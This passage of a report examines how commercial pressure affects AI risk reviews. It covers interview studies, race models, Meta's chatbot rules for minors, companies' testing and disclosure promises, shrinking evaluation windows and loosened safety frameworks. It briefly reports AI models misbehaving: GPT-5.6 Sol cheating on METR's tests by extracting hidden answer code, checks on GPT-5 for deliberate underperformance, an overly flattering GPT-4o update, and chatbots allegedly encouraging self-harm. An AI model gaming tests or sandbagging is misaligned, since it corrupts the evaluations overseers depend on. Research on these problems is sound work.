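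Reorganisations disrupt risk reviews even when nobody intends them to, because reviewers without formal authority rely on knowing whom to persuade. The intern who looked for evidence on safeguards had three bosses in three months. Cuts do more lasting damage. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many describe severely understaffed responsible AI teams, and some of the specialists on those teams had little job security.

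Investors can influence a risk review without knowing it exists. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's argument that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company founded to be careful would then have to behave much like its rivals to stay at the frontier. Start-ups may have to close if a launch slips past the next funding round, and Deng and colleagues found that staff at start-ups had more trouble getting support for work on risks than staff at large companies.

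Any of these pressures can also distort the risk estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while its rivals kept building. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. This kind of pressure is probably the hardest for outsiders to detect, since test results are often ambiguous and people can read them hopefully without being dishonest.

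### What people who do this work report

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. The interviewees most often described companies that acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their jobs, and employers most commonly judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue. Some got people to listen by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. At a workshop on the early findings, several groups recommended that someone be able to stop an AI system without being overruled.

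The people Ali and colleagues interviewed a few years later met more goodwill but still had little authority. Their main obstacles were launch deadlines, performance metrics and reorganisations, and many felt that raising a concern put their careers at risk. One man left a company because he expected to have to tell senior colleagues to stop a launch and would have had no protection if he did. The researchers also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One ignored recommendation is enough to put an auditor in that group, so the figure doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored.

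In studies from 2023 onwards, Deng and colleagues found more specialised jobs and more routine testing than in earlier ones, and a few companies that counted safety documentation in performance reviews. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Several report that leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

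The 25 product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards set higher up, though co-workers often see product managers as gatekeepers who decide what ships. Some assumed that another team had already checked for harm. The researchers also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, of whom 37 per cent said that a lack of incentives made it harder to use AI responsibly. Only 14 per cent had done any red teaming. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because nearly a quarter of the sample worked in product marketing and people could take part if they merely used AI tools at work.

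People whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of having done red teaming. The paper overstates this by saying a policy made the practice up to fourteen times more likely. If 3 per cent of people without a policy did red teaming, the same odds ratio would imply about 31 per cent of those with one, or ten times as many. The difference is still large, but companies that already do red teaming may be more likely to write policies. Commitment from leaders was associated with 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of each practice in the survey.

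Most of this research comes from Western countries. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17people in China who did red teaming or related work and who also described resistance and inertia in their organisations. The researchers recommend red teaming throughout development. However, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and only about six worked on these risks inside technology companies.

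Interviews are good evidence that commercial pressure can reach a risk review by a particular route, and of how that route works. If a reviewer accurately remembers a manager refusing to move a deadline, it has happened at least once. Her account doesn't show how often it happens, or whether the product hurt more people as a result. The samples are also skewed in ways that are hard to correct. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who declined may have seen more serious problems than those who took part, or less serious ones.

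The executives who set launch dates rarely appear in these studies. Ali and colleagues did interview one director at a large company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He said that ethical problems had never come up close to a launch.

Researchers could learn more by watching decisions as people make them, but that requires access. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Companies have better evidence in their files. They could compare what happened to problems that reviewers found two months before launch with what happened to similarly severe problems found in the final two weeks.

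### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition would affect safety even if everyone involved were rational. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

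A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

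s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ set to 1, it comes out as follows:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| A rival's success is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More teams and more hostility therefore make the race more dangerous, and so, less obviously, does more information. With two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams learn their own capabilities, and is also 67 per cent if they know each other's. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front.

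These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model assumes a single prize, but a companion app that launches second can still find subscribers, and several frontier developers sell competing models. It also treats every precaution as a delay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all competitors equally.

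*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a company will race, however bad the catastrophe could be, if it expects its rival to launch an equally dangerous system next month. The company would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it waited, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. The argument fails if the company can build a safer system than its rival would, or if its waiting persuades the rival to wait.

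*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines that last possibility. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. When the danger is low, the firms always race, provided a further condition on how heavily they discount the future also holds. When it is high, they can sustain a joint pause, and racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. Information about a rival does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' single race but helps when firms can respond to each other, because each needs to see that the other has slowed down.

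In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but they raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Participants did not play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

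The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on those patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company's risks fall partly on other people.

### A worked example

A company can have a financial reason to skip a test even when it isn't racing competitors. Suppose more testing would cut the chance of a serious incident from 10 to 4 per cent, but the delay would cost the company 30 million dollars. An incident would cost the company 200 million and everyone else 1 billion. On average, the extra testing would then save the company only 12 million, less than the cost of the delay, but would save everyone else 60 million.

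Testing reduces the company's expected loss by 6 per cent of 200 million, or 12 million. That is less than the 30 million cost of the delay, so the company ships. If everybody's losses are counted, testing would have saved 6 per cent of 1.2 billion, or 72 million, which is well worth the delay. This can happen even when everyone at the company is careful and judges the risk correctly.

If the company were liable for half of the outside harm, an incident would cost it 700 million and testing would save it 42 million, so it would choose to test. The break-even point is 30 per cent of the outside harm. The company's choice depends on the share it expects to pay, however. If the law makes it liable for half but only half of the victims' claims succeed, it expects to pay a quarter. Testing would then save it 27 million, so it would ship without testing.

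The risk estimate matters just as much. If staff under pressure persuade themselves that testing would cut the risk by only three percentage points, the saving under half liability falls from 42 million to 21 million, and the company again chooses to ship even though the law has not changed.

A rival can also change the decision. Suppose that 20 million of the 30 million is business lost to a competitor that launches first, and only 10 million is the cost of the extra time and testing. If both firms test, neither loses customers to the other. The table shows the company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both firms shipping at once:

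| | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests, with no liability for outside harm | +2 | −18 |
| Company tests, liable for half of outside harm | +32 | +12 |
| Company ships | +20 | 0 |

Without liability, both firms would be slightly better off if both tested. But if the rival promises to wait whatever happens, shipping becomes more tempting, because the company could then take 20 million of the rival's business. The promise works only if it is conditional. If the rival will wait only as long as the company does, and can see at once if the company stops waiting, the company is choosing between +2 for testing and 0 for shipping, so it tests. Half liability is more robust, because testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

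### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

A company can carry out a review and still approve a rule that causes trouble, as Meta did with its chatbots. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of an August Reuters report, describes an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the chatbots could say. It permitted them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

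Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

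Reviewers had clearly considered the risk, since they drew a line at a particular age. The document does not explain why they chose that age. They may have wanted to keep young users talking, or they may have misjudged this case while trying to settle hundreds of awkward ones quickly.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), citing documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes a message in which an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls, but the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. Zuckerberg rejected the controls, though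 he also opposed explicit conversations with minors. Stone called the state's account inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

If the filing is accurate, safety staff identified the danger and were overruled. That fits the pattern in the interview studies, but the published extracts contain no commercial reason for the decision. Evidence that executives had weighed the controls against growth in young users would greatly strengthen the case that commercial pressure influenced it.

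### When safety pays

Commercial incentives can also favour a careful review, because customers may insist on one, especially businesses that would share the blame for a failure. In some of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, teams got more support for making their models explainable once customers had asked for it. In the worked example, if a hospital group would sign a contract worth 25 million in profit only after seeing the extra test results, the company's gain from testing would rise to 37 million, enough to justify the delay.

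Problems are usually cheaper to fix before launch, as several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees told their managers. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another said that teams often feared his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but that this did not happen in practice. Staff in many studies also used the threat of lawsuits and regulation to win managers' support.

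A good reputation can bring in customers too. When Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. But the refusal also led the US Defense Department to cut its use of Anthropic's models and label the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later. The burst of downloads followed a political dispute, so it is weak evidence that people would wait an extra month for a better-tested chatbot.

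Recruitment is harder to assess. Skilled people leave companies that ignore their warnings, and replacing them is expensive. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes laboratories that attract leading researchers with ever-growing pay, so a company with a poor safety record may still be able to recruit by offering more money.

The commercial case for reducing a risk is strongest when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace, and falls on a customer who can leave. The companion app's maker has a strong commercial reason to protect its conversation logs, because a leak would be in the news the next day and subscribers would cancel. It has little commercial reason to reduce emotional dependence, because few users would blame the app for it, and until they do, it increases revenue. Deng and colleagues cite warnings that safety work may become a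 branding exercise if staff defend it only on grounds of profit, and such an exercise would leave out risks like dependence.

Even a company that cares mainly about sales will often adopt an inexpensive safeguard on its merits if someone proposes it early. The company is likely to reject the same safeguard in the final week, when a rival has just launched and money is running out, unless somebody outside the product team can stop the release.

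Catastrophic risks are the hardest to leave to the market, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the company in the worked example had only 400 million dollars, testing could save it at most 24 million, whether an incident did 1 billion dollars of damage or 100 billion. It would ship even if it were liable for all the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the need to survive makes this worse, pushing companies to take even less care over rare disasters. It proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, with insurers requiring minimum safety measures. The insurers would then have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, using evidence largely from the companies they insure.

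## Whether companies kept their testing and disclosure promises

Commercial pressure gives companies reasons to cut reviews short, and outsiders rarely see whether they did. But outsiders can compare companies' public promises with their later actions. Most of the promises about testing and disclosure come from the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

### What the companies promised

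The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to have both staff and outside experts red-team every major new model within scope for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and bias. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its safety evaluations, main limitations and adversarial testing results. Developers now call such a report a system card or model card. The other commitments include protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and marking AI-made images.

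The July promise applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and neither promise states how long testing should last or when a report is due. A company could test for a week and publish its report three months after launch without technically breaking either promise, though most readers would expect a safety report when the model is released.

In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried this out and how outsiders were involved. They may withhold information that would increase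 risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm. That exception is wide because each company judges for itself whether its secrets outweigh the public's interest in them.

### Scores for compliance

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does external red teaming. Two researchers scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the scores at first and settled the rest with their co-authors.

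The average was 53 per cent and the median 50. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every kind of risk in the commitments. Protection of model weights did worst. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for it and the body 22.9, but the scores of the individual companies fit 17.)

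The average score of 53 per cent may understate how many promises companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies had promised to publish evidence only under the reporting commitment. A company may, for example, protect its model weights well without disclosing how. But the rubric is lenient in other ways. Half of the signatories got credit for watermarking even though they made no image or audio models. No indicator covers timing, so a report published months after a launch could still earn the point.

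The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' commitments, found that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part. The list later grew to 20 signatories, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework. Meta and xAI have since published full frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found none at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

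A company can also keep the promise by publishing a document that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve published frameworks used hedged wording even for major steps such as pausing development. This makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word, and a compliance count can therefore overrate the company that promised least.

### GPT-4o and the single week of testing

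OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That summer, a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal quoted three unnamed people who said members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, separately confirmed the central fact that the evaluations took place within one week. The representative said that a week was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat it. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

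OpenAI's team had prepared for the one-week window for testing GPT-4o. It rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with executives that the company would launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. That was a sensible fallback because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing the riskier model. The week was for testing catastrophic risks. Outside red teaming ran much longer, from early March to late June, according to a passage of the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It continued for about six weeks after the model's public release.

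OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. The card can fairly be called late, but the delay is hard to call a breach because the White House commitments set no deadline.

### From months to days

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025) cast doubt on OpenAI's promise of more testing time. It reported that testers once had six months to test GPT-4 but now had days to test new models such as o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some had less than a week, and attributed the word "reckless" to an unnamed tester.

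The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints in the report. The first is that OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models, to see how much they could help someone determined to misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon, but had done so only for older and weaker models. The second is that it tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is complete, and then released slightly different models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

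The complaint about specially trained versions has some written support, since the safety report for o3-mini gives a result from such a version only for GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch but never said how long any of them had the model. The comparison is probably between six months for the whole effort and the "days" that particular testers got.

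Published access times give a better idea of the pattern. miclchen collected them with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results:

| Launch | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
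| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

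The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. Many launches are missing from the list because nobody disclosed a duration, so those on it may not be typical. The listed testing windows don't decline steadily after 2024. They were already short by then at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and GPT-5 had the longest of the ten.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Only GPT-5's evaluation came close. The code is a useful comparison for the earlier launches, but their developers had not promised to meet it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. However, longer access may delay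 the release.

### Missing reports in spring 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which makes it hard to argue that the White House commitment didn't apply. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card was still missing. Google DeepMind told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after launch.

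Google did not answer questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain what role outsiders play in testing. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed the delay on growing pressure to be first. She may be right, but Google gave no reason, and a slow approval process could also explain the delay. OpenAI had a similar lapse earlier that year, when it published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release.

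OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. The scope clause supports that reading if GPT-4.1 was no more powerful than the best models already available. But Jurinčić, a security tester whose team at SplxAI found weaknesses in the model, told CyberScoop that he saw less difference between frontier and other models than OpenAI did. He expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI kept comparing it with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses. A promise that covers only frontier models can therefore exclude a model that many people will use.

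A company's commitments could be unclear even to its staff. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

### xAI's record

xAI signed the Seoul commitments and met the February 2025 deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, recounts that a fuller framework followed in August, six months late. It contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

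A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the rule is meant to guard against loss of control, and that this danger is arguably greater with coding models because they act on their own. Her argument is stronger, and xAI could have written an exception for coding models a week earlier if it wanted one.

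xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent. That passes, but a one-point margin is very thin. If the test had 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 46 to 52 per cent, so the true rate could lie on either side of the limit. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release.

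### The launches of 2026

Most disputes in 2026 have been about what a company's own rules required. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

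The safety report is public, so only its interpretation is in dispute, and no independent party was responsible for settling that before the launch. Such disputes may now have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that the law doesn't clearly define a violation.

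On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public used the model for seven days before any report on it appeared. The dates and scores support her inference, but Google has not confirmed it.

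Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of the model. Apollo had received its first checkpoint 12 days before the launch on 5 February, and it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic still met its promise to the White House to use outside testers, because British and American government institutes examined the model. The promise does not require outside testers to finish their assessments.

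OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) received the model's unedited reasoning, information about incidents inside the company, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential material. METR reports that the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

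### How to judge the record

The cases above are all lapses because those are what journalists and campaigners look for. A fair count starts with all of a company's launches. Suppose a developer releases 30 models and updates in a year, and three come out without a card. The failure rate is 10 per cent if the promise applies to all 30, but 25 per cent if only 12 were powerful enough for it to apply and all three failures were among them. Whoever does the counting should therefore decide which launches the promise covers before learning which ones had cards.

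The largest American developers now seem to publish some kind of model card routinely. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which compares the contents of these cards, includes cards for recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. However, a collection of cards does not show which models launched without one. A count of launches also leaves out models that a company held back. For example, Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

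The cards also vary in content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 of them and found technical categories in more than 90 per cent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. A count that gives one point per card would not show this difference.

Late cards belong in a separate category from missing ones, because researchers can still use a card that arrives after three weeks to check the developer's claims. But delays matter more when developers replace models quickly. If a successor replaces a model after six months, a card published on day 87 is missing for almost half the time that people are relying on the model. Recording the number of days is therefore more informative than marking each card "published" or "not published".

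A missing document is weaker evidence of danger than a missing test. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and had only failed to publish the document. If so, the delay made users no less safe, though they had to take Google's word for it. Anthropic published the document for Claude Opus 4.6, but one of the assessments had not been done. A score based on disclosure alone would rank Anthropic higher, which it deserves for its openness, but would not show which model had been tested better.

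The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged users to harm themselves. If a court accepted such a claim, it would establish that a product did harm, but not necessarily that its maker had skipped a promised test. Internal documents that emerge in these cases could be better evidence of whether it did than the verdict.

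### Could automation explain shorter testing?

OpenAI's explanation for shorter testing is plausible. Software can run and grade thousands of conversations overnight, so a week of testing in 2026 may involve more work than a month did in 2023. A larger team can also do the same work in less time, since 20 people working for five days do as much as four people working for 25.

Some automated methods also find problems that older ones miss. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the openings of real, anonymised conversations with earlier models, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the results. It gave a stronger signal than traditional tests, and when researchers applied it to past releases, it helped identify kinds of failure that nobody was tracking at the time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes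 an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

But conversations with earlier models contain few examples of what people will attempt only once a model is more capable. Automated scores can also be unreliable when the model cheats on the test. METR tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in hours of human work, before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 50%. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust, and running the same tests faster would not have made them more reliable.

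A company that says automation shortened its testing could support that claim by publishing how long each kind of testing took before and after the change. The automated parts should take less time, while work that depends on people, such as a biologist probing for dangerous advice or a trial with volunteers, should take about as long as before. If the human work shrank just as much, pressure to meet the launch date is the more likely explanation.

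Better still, the company could run both processes on the same models. Suppose 50 serious faults were found in five older models after their release. A six-week review done mostly by people finds 40 of them, and a one-week review done mostly by software finds 45. The faster review would look like an improvement, unless all five faults it missed were ones only a biologist would notice. The comparison would be fair only if neither the software's designers nor the human reviewers knew about the faults in advance.

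The company should also track serious faults that appear after each launch, using the same monitoring each time. The overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 would count as one such fault. If testing time falls from six weeks to one and the number of faults holds steady, the shorter review is probably as good as the longer one.

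## How companies have rewritten their safety frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it before release. The companion chatbot failed its launch criterion because its possible miss rate was 0.56 per cent and the limit was 0.5 per cent. If its maker had quietly raised the limit to 0.6 per cent the day before, the app would have passed, and an outsider checking the launch against the new limit would have found no violation.

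Safety frameworks are mostly voluntary, and the companies that write them can amend them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

### What the old and new texts require

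These are the main changes that relaxed a duty, with the reason each company gave:

| Date | Old duty | New duty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Run full tests every three months, using tests fixed in advance | Run them every six months, and argue from all the evidence that the model is well short of a threshold | Short intervals led to rushed tests, and fixed tests go out of date |
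| April 2025, OpenAI | Release only models whose risk after mitigation is "medium" or lower | Release highly capable models once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed way to check the safeguards |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Track persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Deal with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse | It doesn't fit the criteria for severe harm |
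| April 2025, OpenAI | No allowance for what rivals do | May relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival's release would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Independent audits of test results, and safety drills at least once a year | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and can get it; drills no longer a priority | Continuous red teaming is more durable than drills; none given for the audits |
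| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Protect models from theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Leave out all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger lies elsewhere |
| February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Don't train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Carry out the company's own plans, and meet stricter standards only if rivals do | If careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace |
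| July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Anthropic made the largest change, in February 2026. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level.

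Anthropic now divides that duty into a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The lists can differ greatly. For a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could steal the model. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses.

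Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if, for example, four competitors are close behind, three of them careful and one careless, although a promise would be most useful in this kind of race. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

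OpenAI's rule on releases changed less than its wording suggests. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI repeated its capability tests after adding mitigations and released the model only if every score was medium or lower (OpenAI, 2023). A model trained to refuse dangerous requests could score low on these tests and still give full answers to anyone who got around the refusals. Testing each safeguard directly, as OpenAI has promised to do since 2025, is a better method. However, the 2023 version defined "medium" for each kind of risk, while outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has minimised a risk "sufficiently".

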